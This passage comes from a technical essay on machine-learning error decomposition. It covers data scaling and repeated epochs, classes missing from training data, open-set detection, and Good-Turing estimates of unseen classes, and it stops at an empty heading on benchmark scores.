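A common shortcut is to train once on all the data and read the learning curve from the intermediate losses. Hoffmann and colleagues warn against this because training usually lowers the learning rate (the size of each step) gradually until the planned end of the run. Halfway through, the learning rate is still high, so the model has a higher loss than one whose schedule was planned for half the data. The shortcut therefore overestimates the loss for smaller datasets.

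The formula also assumes that the data term is the same for every model size, whereas in the binned example the estimation error was proportional to the number of bins. Hoffmann and colleagues justified the assumption by pointing out that the convergence rate of gradient methods need not depend on the number of parameters. Later work has questioned this assumption. *Skaling* (2026) compares the additive formula with one in which size and data interact. When both were fitted to an L-shaped subset of one published set of runs, the additive formula's error in far extrapolation was about six times the other's (9.8 against 1.6). When both were fitted to the full set, the errors were nearly equal (2.5 against 2.3).

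If size and data interact, a team can still recover the split by fixing N and letting D go to infinity in the fitted formula. The loss that remains above E is the approximation error, and the rest of the excess loss is the data term for that model size.

### Repeating a limited supply of text

Developers who run out of new text can train on the same text for several full passes, called *epochs*. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, points out that the Chinchilla formula does not distinguish the number of tokens seen in training, including repeats, from the number of tokens available, and that it cannot describe overfitting. The formula also predicts an infinite loss as the data shrink to nothing, whereas a model that has learned nothing and guesses has a finite loss.

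Training on the same text again helps to separate the two parts of the data term, estimation error and optimisation error. Another pass cannot change the empirical risk minimiser for that text, so any improvement is a reduction in optimisation error.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this improvement on models with 23 million to 361 million parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs. They also trained each model size on different amounts of fresh text, to express the gain from repetition as an equivalent number of fresh tokens. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. A second epoch therefore gave these models nearly all of the improvement that doubling the data with fresh text would have given. A team that treats the single-pass data term as pure estimation error will overestimate how much new data it needs.

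The benefit of repeating data runs out after several epochs. Chai and Xiong define the critical epoch count as the point where repeated tokens are worth on average half as much as fresh ones. They found that this count was approximately 2.7·(D/N)^0.24, where D includes the repeats, which gives five or six epochs at 20 training tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. Past that point, repetition can do harm. In about a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single epoch on the same text, the repeated run had the higher final loss.

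When the supply of text is fixed, larger models do best with fewer repetitions. With one billion different tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. The order of the text also matters. Repeating one block of text several times before moving on to the next raised the loss substantially, by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spreading the repeats out.

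Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether the data term depends on model size. They trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million unique tokens, and tuned the number of epochs and the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The additive formula predicts that moving from 100 million to 400 million tokens will reduce every model's loss by the same amount. The larger models improved more, which agrees with the classical result that estimation error grows with the size of the model class.

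Part of the harm from repeating data depends on the training settings. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds an overfitting penalty to the Chinchilla formula and fits it to hundreds of models with up to one billion parameters. Strong weight decay reduced the penalty by about 70%.

### Fixed data and unlimited model size

A team can also hold the data fixed and increase the model size. The approximation error then shrinks towards zero, and the loss levels off at the Bayes risk plus the estimation error. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) did this with 200 million tokens of web text.

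With standard settings, the loss had no limit to extrapolate to, because it eventually rose with more epochs and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss was 3.75. Kim and colleagues then tuned the weight decay for each model size and found that the largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this tuning, the loss fell steadily with size, following 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. Their model with 300 million parameters had a loss of 3.57, so making it infinitely large would lower the loss only to 3.43, a drop of about 0.14.

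To estimate the gain from more data, they repeated the procedure with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a second curve to the estimated losses at unlimited model size. The floor of this curve, the estimated loss with unlimited data and model size, was between 1.89 and 1.96 for the three training recipes they compared. At 200 million tokens, the tuned recipe's estimation error is therefore about 1.5, ten times the gain from unlimited model size.

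The exact value of the floor is unreliable because it comes from a curve with three constants fitted to four points, most of which are extrapolations. With the fitted exponent of about 0.24, the data term would still be around 0.9 at 1.6 billion tokens, so the curve was far from flat. But comparing the benefits of more data and a larger model doesn't require an exact floor. If the true floor were 0.5 higher, the estimation error would still be about seven times the gain from a larger model.

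Much of that estimation error could be removed without new text. Averaging the outputs of more and more separately trained 300-million-parameter models gave an estimated limit of 3.34, below the 3.43 of a single infinitely large model. Training each member for longer with less weight decay lowered the limit to 3.27, and letting the members grow as well lowered it to 3.17. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to reach 3.17. Matching the best ensemble they actually trained would take 3.75 times as much data. A single 300-million-parameter model trained on text generated by an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement, so the final model can keep most of the gain without needing more compute to run.

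A test on mathematical text gave a similar result. Starting from an existing model with 3 billion parameters, Kim and colleagues trained an ensemble of eight models on 4 billion tokens. The ensemble averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, against 39.2% for a single model trained with reference settings on all 73 billion tokens. Some of the advantage came from better settings. Smaller batches and repeated epochs alone raised a single model from 30.6% to 35.8% on the same 4 billion tokens. Before pricing new data, a team whose learning curve is still falling steeply should therefore retune the weight decay, try a second epoch and ensemble a few models, then measure the curve again with the improved recipe.

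## Which error a missing class causes

The methods so far estimate the two errors on a single distribution, so they miss errors on any class that the held-out data also lack. "The training data lacked this class" can describe four situations, each with a different remedy:

| Situation | Where the error belongs | Does more data of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| *Rare class*: the source produces it, but the sample has few or no examples | Estimation error | Yes |
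| *Excluded class*: the source never produces it | Neither error | Only if an assumption makes the class detectable |
| *Class without an output*: the classifier cannot name it | Approximation error | No |
| *Hidden class*: it appears under another class's label, and the inputs cannot tell the two apart | Bayes risk | No |

The model usually has no output for an excluded class either, because teams tend to take their list of labels from the training data.

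### Rare classes

Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a disease, both in the population sampled for training and in deployment. The chance that a random sample of n patients includes no cases is 0.999^n, which is 37% for 1,000 patients and 0.7% for 5,000. A different sample of the same size might have included the disease, so the error caused by its absence is estimation error.

One case is rarely enough to learn from. A sample of 5,000 patients has five cases on average, and a hospital that wants about fifty cases needs 50,000 patients. Missing every case adds at most 0.001 to the risk under zero-one loss, so the overall test error will hardly change. If missing this disease is much worse than other mistakes, the hospital needs to measure the error on these cases separately or give them more weight in the loss.

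Some software builds the list of labels from the sample, so the model class depends on the sample. If the sample contains no case of the disease, the classifier has no output for it. Listing the diseases in advance keeps the model class fixed.

### Excluded classes

Suppose a hospital treats only adults, and a clinic uses its model on children too. The hospital's records will never include a disease that occurs only in childhood, however many are collected. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the idea that more data reduces a learner's ignorance assumes a fixed setting, including a fixed distribution. The estimation and approximation errors could both be zero on the hospital's own patients while the model misses every case of the childhood disease at the clinic.

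A version of the split with two distributions has a place for this error. Write R_T for risk on the training distribution and R_D for risk on the deployment distribution. Let c_T and c_D be the members of the model class with the lowest R_T and R_D, and b_D the Bayes predictor for deployment. For the empirical risk minimiser e,

R_D(e) − R_D(b_D) = [R_D(e) − R_D(c_T)] + [R_D(c_T) − R_D(c_D)] + [R_D(c_D) − R_D(b_D)]

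The first bracket is the effect of having a finite sample, and it normally goes to zero as e approaches c_T. It can be negative, because c_T is the best choice for a different distribution. The middle bracket is the *mismatch*, the error added by targeting the best predictor for the wrong distribution. It doesn't depend on the sample, so more data from the training source cannot reduce it. The last bracket is the approximation error on the deployment distribution.

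Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, similarly list "domain shift" as a separate source of uncertainty, next to imperfect training, finite data and a misspecified model class. They note that removing it typically takes new data, recalibration or knowledge of the domain. They measure it as the distance between the rules that link inputs to labels in the two domains. This measure can overlook an excluded class, even when the mismatch between the domains is large. The childhood disease may follow the same rule everywhere, but the hospital never sees the patients to whom that part of the rule applies.

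### Classes without an output

A closed-set classifier can output only the labels it was trained on, so it is wrong on every example of a new class. If the new class makes up a fraction α of deployment examples, no closed-set classifier can have a deployment risk below α. If the inputs also separate all the classes perfectly, the Bayes risk is zero and the approximation error is at least α.

When classes overlap, the approximation error from a missing class can be smaller than that class's share of deployment. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives an example in which an unseen class makes up 40% of deployment, two known classes make up 30% each, and the inputs carry no information about the class. The best closed-set classifier always names the same known class and is wrong 70% of the time. A classifier with an output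 for the unseen class would always choose that output and be wrong 60% of the time. The missing output therefore raises the error rate by 10 percentage points.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses separate notation for the two kinds of model class. One contains classifiers with the K known labels, and the other contains classifiers with an extra label, K + 1, which all unseen classes share. Because they share this label, a classifier that flags a new disease as "none of the known ones" counts as correct, even if it cannot name the disease.

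### Hidden classes

*Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (Zhang, Zhao and Zhou, 2020) describes community health centres that train a model to diagnose patients with a cough and shortness of breath. Some of these patients have lung cancer, but the centres have no CT scanner, so the training data includes them under the labels asthma or pneumonia.

Suppose that of 100 patients with identical records, 60 have asthma, 30 have pneumonia and 10 have lung cancer. The Bayes predictor predicts asthma for all of them and is wrong for 40. Adding an output for lung cancer would change nothing, because asthma would still be the best prediction for this record. Data from more patients with the same measurements wouldn't help either.

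The centres' own test set would understate the error. If they recorded half of the cancers as asthma and half as pneumonia, their files would list 65 cases of asthma and 35 of pneumonia, and the model would appear to be wrong for 35 patients instead of 40. To detect the difference, someone has to establish the true diagnosis for at least some patients.

A CT scan that identified every cancer would lower the Bayes risk for this group from 0.40 to 0.30. As with the laboratory test in the first section, a model class that could not use the result would gain nothing. If it had no output for lung cancer, its approximation error would rise from zero to 0.10, and lung cancer would change from a hidden class to a class without an output. The centres therefore need the scans, corrected labels and a new output. They may also need more patients because, as *JUCAL* notes, adding measurements tends to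 increase epistemic uncertainty even when it reduces aleatoric uncertainty.

Better measurements do not always exist. *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems* distinguishes classes that are inseparable by definition from classes that the chosen features fail to separate. The lower-case letter "l" and the numeral "1" have the same shape in many fonts, so a sharper image of the character alone won't separate them. The features recorded for a set of shells may be enough to sort them by shape, but not by the time of day they were collected.

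Low confidence alone cannot identify a hidden class. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model may be unsure about a patient because the patient belongs to an unknown class or because the measurements do not separate two known classes. In a later version of *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns*, they add that users generally blame poor results on the algorithm or on too few labelled examples. Their method looks for new features instead.

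### An unseen class in 8% of cases

Suppose that a closed-set classifier has an error rate of 3% on the known classes, and that an unseen class makes up 8% of deployment. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning*, write the total risk as a weighted average. If α is the unseen share, k the error on known classes and u the error on the unseen class, then

total error = (1 − α)·k + α·u

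| Change | Calculation | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 × 0.03 + 0.08 × 1 | 10.8% |
| Cut known-class error to 1% | 0.92 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 1 | 8.9% |
| Add the class, with 5% error on it | 0.92 × 0.03 + 0.08 × 0.05 | 3.2% |

A test set from the training source contains only known classes, so the change in the second row cuts the error measured there by two thirds, from 3% to 1%. In deployment, the same change removes only 17% of the error, while adding the missing class removes 71%.

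Adding a class can make the classifier worse on the old classes, because it can now confuse them with the new one. In this example, adding the class is still the better choice as long as the known-class error stays below about 9.3%. If the new class made up less than about 2% of deployment data, cutting the known-class error from 3% to 1% would help more than adding the class.

### Whether an unseen class is estimation error

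In *Model Rectification via Unknown Unknowns Extraction from Deployment Samples*, Abrahao, Wang and colleagues (2021) classify errors from unseen classes as estimation error. They define the two errors in the usual way, but attribute estimation error to deficiencies in the training data. They aim to reduce it "under the assumption of a fixed hypothesis space". They consider only classes that the inputs can separate from the known ones, and assume that no training example is mislabelled, which excludes hidden classes.

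Their repair breaks the assumption of a fixed model class. It starts with a classifier that has m labels, picks out likely members of unseen classes from a sample of deployment data, and retrains with an additional label, m + 1. No classifier in the original model class can output m + 1, so the repair enlarges the model class. Relative to the original model class, the unseen share is approximation error.

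One could defend the definition by saying that the class had m + 1 labels from the start and that the first model never used the last one. The model class is then fixed, but the repair still draws on a new source of data. The 8% example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose that the Bayes risk is zero, that unlimited data from the training source would lower the known-class error from 3% to 1%, and that the best classifier with the extra label has an error of 1% on every class, including the new one. Suppose also that a model never outputs a label for which it had no examples. The two-distribution formula then gives:

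| Part of the deployment error | Class with known labels only | Class with the extra label |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 0.0892 | 0.0100 |
| Mismatch | 0 | 0.0792 |
| Effect of the finite sample | 0.0184 | 0.0184 |
| Total | 0.1076 | 0.1076 |

When the class includes the extra label, the mismatch and the finite-sample effect both count as estimation error under Abrahao and colleagues' definition, for a total of 0.0976. More data from the training source can remove only 0.0184 of this. A team that attributed the whole amount to a shortage of data would therefore expect a gain of almost ten percentage points from collecting more, when the actual gain would be less than two.

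An assumption about the unseen class can turn part of the mismatch into ordinary estimation error. Fang and colleagues (2021) prove that, with an extra label for the unseen class, the estimation error can shrink at a rate close to 1/√n even when the training data include no examples of it. They create artificial inputs spread over the input space and treat those in regions with little or no training data as examples of the unseen class. The proof also requires the model class to contain a classifier that separates known from unseen classes perfectly. If the real unseen class looks much like a known one, the artificial examples will be in the wrong places.

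### Detecting a class without examples

Without such an assumption, even the largest possible model class is not enough. Garov and Chaudhuri consider a learner that sees only known classes in training and must sort deployment inputs into known and unseen. They allow every possible classifier and require that the known and unseen classes never overlap, so the approximation error and the Bayes risk are both zero. The learner can draw as many training examples as it likes. They prove that every method has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) on some such problem, where α is the share of deployment inputs that come from unseen classes. When α is 8%, this limit is 7.4%, while a method that never labels an input as unseen has an error of 8%.

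If the sample size is fixed in advance, the limit is the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2, where α is the unseen class's share of cases. The argument uses 3N possible inputs, 2N from known classes and N from the unseen class, all equally likely within their group. A training sample of size N covers at most half of the known-class inputs, and nothing distinguishes the rest from the unseen ones. Flagging everything outside the sample is wrong on at least half of the known-class cases, which gives an error of at least (1 − α)/2. Flagging nothing is wrong on every unseen case, which gives an error of α. When α is 8%, the limit is also 8%, so no method can guarantee an improvement over ignoring the unseen class.

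Real unseen classes are usually easier to distinguish from the known ones. Suppose a team knows that every input from an unseen class is farther than some distance τ from every known-class input. It can accept any new input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. This rule never accepts an input from an unseen class, and it flags fewer known-class inputs by mistake as the training data cover more of the known classes. In this case, more data from the known classes therefore helps with an excluded class. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results when the classes do not overlap and the probability density of the known or the unseen inputs changes no faster than a known rate.

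### Uncertainty that only another source can remove

An excluded region of inputs causes the same problem even if every label appears in the training data. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Robin Young constructs an example with two regions. All training examples come from region 0, where every label is a fair coin flip. In region 1, the labels are either all 1 or all 0, with equal probability, and an unknown bit J determines which. The task is to predict a label in region 1.

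The training examples contain no information about J, so even after a million of them, a prediction for region 1 is still wrong half the time. A single label from region 1 reveals J and removes the error. If the model class contains both possible rules, this is all estimation error. None of it is approximation error, because the class contains the correct rule, and none of it is Bayes risk, because J fixes the label.

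Researchers often define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data can remove, and often measure it by *mutual information*, which here is how much knowing J would reduce uncertainty about the label. In the two-region example, the mutual information stays at one bit no matter how much data comes from region 0. This uncertainty is therefore epistemic by that measure, but it doesn't fit the definition if "more data" means more data from region 0.

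Young resolves this by specifying an *acquisition class*, the set of available data-collection plans. Further random draws from the training source form one class, and adding plans that also sample from region 1 gives a larger one. Uncertainty then has three parts: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more draws from the same source can remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only a different source can remove. The second corresponds roughly to estimation error and the third to the mismatch.

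Suppose instead that the labels in region 1 are noisy, and each disagrees with J with probability 0.1. The mutual information is then 0.368 nats, or about half a bit. Ten labels from region 1 reduce it to at most 0.006 nats, but no amount of data from region 0 reduces it at all.

Often the training source does contain the missing region, but examples from it are rare. If a share η of the training examples falls in region 1, the number of examples needed grows like 1/η. With η = 0.001, at least a quarter of the original 0.368 nats remains until the sample reaches about 780 examples, and Young's upper bound falls below 0.01 only at about 11,500. With η = 0.0001, both sample sizes are ten times larger. A class is therefore effectively excluded if its share is far below 1/n, where n is the number of examples a team can collect. Collecting ten examples of that class directly may cost much less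 than sampling until ten turn up.

Young also proves that more data from the training source can increase the epistemic part. In a simulation with two candidate rules that agree wherever training data occur and differ elsewhere, the mutual information rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 examples to 0.0145 with 32. This rise doesn't mean the predictions got worse, because extra data cannot, on average, increase the total uncertainty about a label. The other part must therefore have fallen at least as much. Young's conclusion that such data are worth "at most zero" applies to the choice between the two rules, and the data can still help with whatever the rules have in common.

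The two-region example also adds to the earlier criticism of ensembles. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the noisy version. The ideal prediction for region 1 was 50%, because it averages over both values of J, and every network learned it. Their disagreement therefore fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true value stayed at 0.368. As in the earlier hospital example, a calibration test would not reveal the problem.

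Networks trained on a single dataset can also disagree strongly for reasons other than the data. For a linear model with more coefficients than examples, Young proves that the variance of an ensemble's predictions at a new input is proportional to the square of the scale of the starting weights, so doubling that scale quadruples the variance even though the data are the same. Disagreement, whether high or low, is therefore not reliable evidence of how well the training data cover an input.

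### How the algorithm fills the gap

A model still makes predictions where it had no data. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, study this case by training on every input in one part of the domain and testing on the rest. Their models are rich enough to fit the training part exactly, so finite data and a limited model class don't explain the errors. The outcome depends on the algorithm's *implicit bias*, its tendency to arrive at some exact fits rather than others. In the two-distribution formula, many predictors tie for c_T, and the algorithm determines which one is learned.

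In one of their examples, three voters each vote +1 or −1 and the model has to learn the majority. In the training data, voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1. Write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the votes. The function

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2

equals the majority on every input that occurs in training. If voters 1 and 2 both vote −1 and voter 3 votes +1, it gives +1, but the majority is −1. If all three vote −1, it gives −3, which has the right sign but the wrong size.

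Abbe and colleagues show that several kinds of model tend towards this function instead of the true majority, because among all exact fits they tend towards the one that puts the least weight on products of many inputs. This function multiplies at most two votes together, while the true formula contains the product of all three. They prove this tendency for random features models, which train only the last layer of a very wide network, and for some linear networks in simpler cases. In experiments with 15 inputs, Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, also came very close to the predicted functions. Some other networks showed the tendency more weakly, and very large learning rates could weaken it too.

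More data from the seen part cannot correct the answer, because the model already fits that part perfectly. Knowledge about the problem can correct it without any new examples. Reversing every vote reverses the majority. Each missing combination is the reverse of one in the training data where voters 1 and 2 vote +1 and the majority is +1. A model that respects this symmetry therefore has to answer −1 for both missing combinations, which is correct.

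A closed-set classifier gives cases from an excluded class one of the known labels, and the implicit bias determines which one. All of these labels are wrong, but some are worse than others. A clinic that uses the adults-only model may be able to tolerate it labelling a childhood disease as an infection that needs further tests, but not as healthy.

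## Estimating how much is missing and finding it

A hospital can use its own labels to estimate how often it will see a disease that is missing from its sample, as long as the disease sometimes occurs in the source of its training data. If the disease never occurs there, the hospital needs data from deployment to find it. If the disease is recorded under another label, the hospital needs a new measurement.

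### Classes that occur once

Suppose that a random sample of 10,000 patient records contains 30 diagnoses that occur exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which goes back to Alan Turing, uses these "singletons" to estimate the missing mass, the total probability of all the diagnoses absent from the sample:

missing mass ≈ number of classes that occur exactly once ÷ sample size

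The result is 30/10,000, so about 0.3% of future patients will have a diagnosis missing from the sample, and a closed-set classifier will misdiagnose all of them.

*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) derives the formula by leaving out one example at a time. When a record is removed, its diagnosis is absent from the other 9,999 only if the record was a singleton. Repeating this for every record gives 30 absent diagnoses in 10,000 trials, and each trial imitates the arrival of a new patient.

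A diagnosis with probability p is absent from n records with probability (1 − p)^n, so the expected missing mass is the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all diagnoses. The expected value of the estimate is the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is the expected missing mass for n − 1 records. The estimate is therefore too high on average, but by at most 1/n.

*NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of discovery with AI, cites general error bounds of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 records, that is one percentage point, more than three times the estimate. The counts give a tighter figure. If f₁ classes occur once and f₂ occur twice, the standard error is roughly √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n. With 30 diagnoses that occur once and 20 that occur twice, it is √70/10,000, or 0.08 percentage points.

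Estimates from small samples are much less reliable. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, asked a language model fifteen times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. It named Saudi Arabia eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each. Three singletons in fifteen answers give an estimate of 0.20, and the missing mass in their reference distribution was 0.21. The close match was partly luck, because the standard error is about 0.18. Their method pulls the estimate towards 0.5 when singletons make up much of the sample. It gave 0.204 here, and across their synthetic distributions it did about as well as plain Good-Turing.

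The estimate is also useless for a single rare class. The earlier disease affects one patient in 1,000. In a sample of 1,000 patients whose other diagnoses are all common, there is no case of it 37% of the time, and the estimate is 0 when the missing mass is 0.001. Another 37% of the time there is exactly one case, and the estimate is 0.001 when nothing is missing. The errors cancel only on average, or when many rare classes contribute to the total. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that, without assumptions about the distribution, the ratio of the estimate to the true value need not approach 1 as the sample grows.

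### How many new classes a larger sample would reveal

The missing mass does not determine the number of missing classes. A sample of 10,000 patient records would contain about 30 singletons if 82 diseases each affected one patient in 10,000. It would also contain about 30 if 3,000 diseases each affected one patient in a million. About 30 diseases would be missing from the sample in the first case, and nearly all 3,000 in the second. The missing mass is 0.3% either way, but doubling the sample would reveal about 19 new diseases in the first case and 30 in the second. The number of diseases that occur exactly twice helps tell the cases apart, because it would be about 15 in the first and usually zero in the second.

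Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, tell the story behind the standard method. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Good and Toulmin later improved on Fisher's answer with the estimate

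new species = 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75

If the new sample is t times as large as the old one, the general formula is t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − …, where fᵢ is the number of classes that occur i times.

The alternating signs come from a series expansion. Let λ be the expected number of times a species appears in the first sample. The species is absent from the first sample with probability e^(−λ) and present in the second with probability 1 − e^(−tλ). The product of these probabilities expands to e^(−λ)·(tλ − t²λ²/2 + t³λ³/6 − …). Since e^(−λ)·λ^i/i! is the probability that the species occurs exactly i times in the first sample, the observed counts can replace these probabilities.

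For 10% more trapping, the formula predicts 11.8 − 0.74 + 0.04, or about 11 new species. It breaks down when the new sample is larger than the original, because the powers of t then magnify random variation in the counts of species caught many times. For four more years of trapping (t = 2), it predicts 8,388 new species from all fifteen of Corbet's counts but −188,220 from the first fourteen.

Orlitsky and colleagues fix this by giving the later terms less weight. They prove that the resulting estimate works for new samples up to about log n times the size of the old one, and that no method can go substantially further for every distribution. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) gives prediction intervals for the Good-Toulmin estimate and a more accurate estimator for the middle range.

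For longer forecasts, Eriksson assumes that the frequencies of rare classes follow a power law, so the forecast's accuracy depends on how well that law fits. If S is the number of classes seen so far and r is the size of the new sample relative to the old, the predicted number of new classes is S·((1 + r)^a − 1), with a = f₁/S. A team with 500 classes, 200 of them singletons, has a = 200/500 = 0.4. If it increased its data tenfold, it would expect about 756 new classes.

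Eriksson also deals with data that arrive in batches. Five members of one household may catch the same rare infection, and counting them separately would make the infection look well sampled. Counting the batches in which each class occurs avoids this.

These estimates all describe further draws from the same source, so they don't cover classes that the sampling process cannot reach. The adults-only hospital could have no singletons, and so an estimated missing mass of zero, even if 8% of the clinic's patients had a disease that occurs only in childhood. The counts also miss any disease that doctors always record under another name.

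### Facts that a language model saw once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses singletons to bound the errors of language models on *arbitrary facts*, where no pattern connects one answer to another. In its main example, a model asked for a birthday that never occurs in the training text can only guess among 365 dates. The share of questions about such birthdays is a missing mass, so we can estimate it by the share of training examples that are singletons.

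Let s be that share, leaving out examples where the answer is "I don't know", and let N be the number of training examples. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6·ln N)/√N − δ

for any learning algorithm. The term δ measures one kind of miscalibration. It compares how much probability the model and the training distribution each give to the answers that the model rates as likely. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of them occur once. That is a good approximation for very large training sets. If δ is zero, the bound is 18% with 100 million examples but only about 8% with one million. They also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most about s. With a large enough training set, s is therefore close to the lowest error rate that a calibrated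 model can reach on facts of this kind.

The bound applies to a model straight after pretraining. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but its δ is large. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had earlier proved a similar result for a setting without questions or "I don't know" answers.

Kalai and colleagues treat errors from inadequate models separately, with a bound that depends on the best classifier the model family can provide. Their example is the trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in the same two words, so any trigram model is wrong on them at least half the time, however much text it trains on. More text about obscure people would reduce the birthday errors,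 but reducing the trigram errors requires a model that looks further back. They also discuss errors on questions unlike the training text, but give no separate bound for them.

### Sorting an unlabelled deployment sample

Deployment data can reveal a class that the training source excludes, even before anyone has labelled them. The method of Abrahao and colleagues works with almost any classifier. Given training data with m known classes, it has five steps:

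1. Draw a random sample of deployment inputs.
2. Give every input in the sample the same dummy label, m + 1, although most of them probably belong to known classes.
3. Add the sample to the training data and run cross-validation, so that each example receives a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
4. Keep the sampled inputs that the models still place in class m + 1, and discard the rest.
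5. Add the kept inputs to the original training data with the label m + 1, and train the final classifier.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records of asthma and 1,000 of pneumonia, and a deployment sample of 100 contains 46 cases of each and 8 of a new disease. Among records that look like asthma, 1,000 have the label "asthma" and 46 from the deployment sample have the dummy label, so the models predict asthma and the method discards those 46. Records that look like the new disease all have the dummy label, so the method keeps them.

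The sample can therefore be too large or too small. A sample of 3,000 would contain 1,380 cases of asthma, more than the 1,000 correct labels, so the method would treat asthma as new. A very small sample would contain too few cases of the new disease to learn from. In the experiments, the best sample size was between 6% and 10% of the deployment set.

Abrahao and colleagues tested the method on images of letters and digits, from which they removed some classes before training. The score is the F-measure, which combines precision and recall and averages the result over all classes:

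| Dataset | Known classes | Openness | Original classifier | Best earlier method | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 10 of 26 | 25.5% | 54.2 | 85.7 | 91.3 |
| Pendigits | 5 of 10 | 18.4% | 69.5 | 92.9 | 97.2 |

"Openness" rises with the share of classes that are unseen. Most of the improvement over the original classifier comes simply from having an output for unseen classes. The fairer comparison is with earlier methods that also have this output, over which the gains are 5.6 and 4.3 points.

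The method provably sorts the sample correctly, on average, if each class is a round, normally distributed cloud of points and the clouds are far enough apart relative to their widths. A new disease whose records look much like those of asthma would fail the separation condition. A known disease that looks different in deployment, perhaps because the clinic has another scanner, could also end up in the new class. Somebody still has to examine the kept records to catch such cases and to name the new diseases, which all share one label.

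### Measuring the error on a class without labels

Unlabelled deployment data can also show how well a classifier handles the unseen class. In *An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) assume that a share θ of deployment inputs comes from the training distribution and the rest comes from new ("augmented") classes. Subtracting θ times the training distribution from the deployment distribution therefore leaves the new classes' part.

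Under zero-one loss, this gives

deployment error = θ·k + (share of deployment inputs not flagged as new) − θ·(share of known-class inputs not flagged as new)

where k is the error rate on known classes, false alarms included. Suppose that θ is 0.92, k is 4%, and the classifier flags 7% of deployment inputs and 1% of known-class inputs. The last two terms are 0.93 − 0.92 × 0.99 = 0.019, which is the share of all deployment inputs that are new but not flagged. The total error is 0.037 + 0.019 = 5.6%. The calculation does not use a single labelled example of the new class.

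Zhang and colleagues apply the same subtraction to a smooth loss, so that a classifier can train on it directly. They prove that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in both the number of labelled examples and the number of unlabelled ones. Collecting more unlabelled deployment data therefore reduces the estimation error, but not the approximation error of the model class.

The result depends on θ, which the team also has to estimate. If the team used 0.90 instead of 0.92 in the example, the estimated share of missed new cases would rise from 1.9% to 3.9%. The usual approach is to find the largest multiple of the known-class distribution that fits inside the deployment distribution. This recovers θ if the known classes produce some kinds of input that the new class never does. In the experiments on handwritten digits, the estimates were close to the true values, and overestimating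 θ did less harm than underestimating it.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with six others on nine datasets, each time treating a random half of the classes as new. They trained on 500 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples and tested on separate ones. Their method had the best average F-measure on eight datasets, including vehicle sensor data, where it scored 77 and the next best method scored 54. On the ninth, Pendigits, it came second with 88, and the best method scored 90.

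### Artificial examples of the unseen class

For open-set learning, Fang and colleagues (2021) use the artificial inputs described in the previous section instead of deployment data. Their guarantee requires that some member of the model class separate known from unseen inputs perfectly, and that this separation can be combined with any other classifier in the class. The artificial inputs must also cover every region where deployment inputs can fall.

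Without the assumption about the model class, their bound has an extra term for the difference between the artificial unseen class and the real one, and more training data does not shrink this term. They list what happens in that case as an open problem.

Fang and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits and varied the weight of the artificial examples. Raising the weight from a very low value improved the detection of letters from other alphabets but worsened the detection of random noise. The best weight therefore depends on what the unseen class looks like, which the team doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues can choose their settings by cross-validation because their unlabelled data come from deployment.

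### Why benchmark scores flatter the detectors

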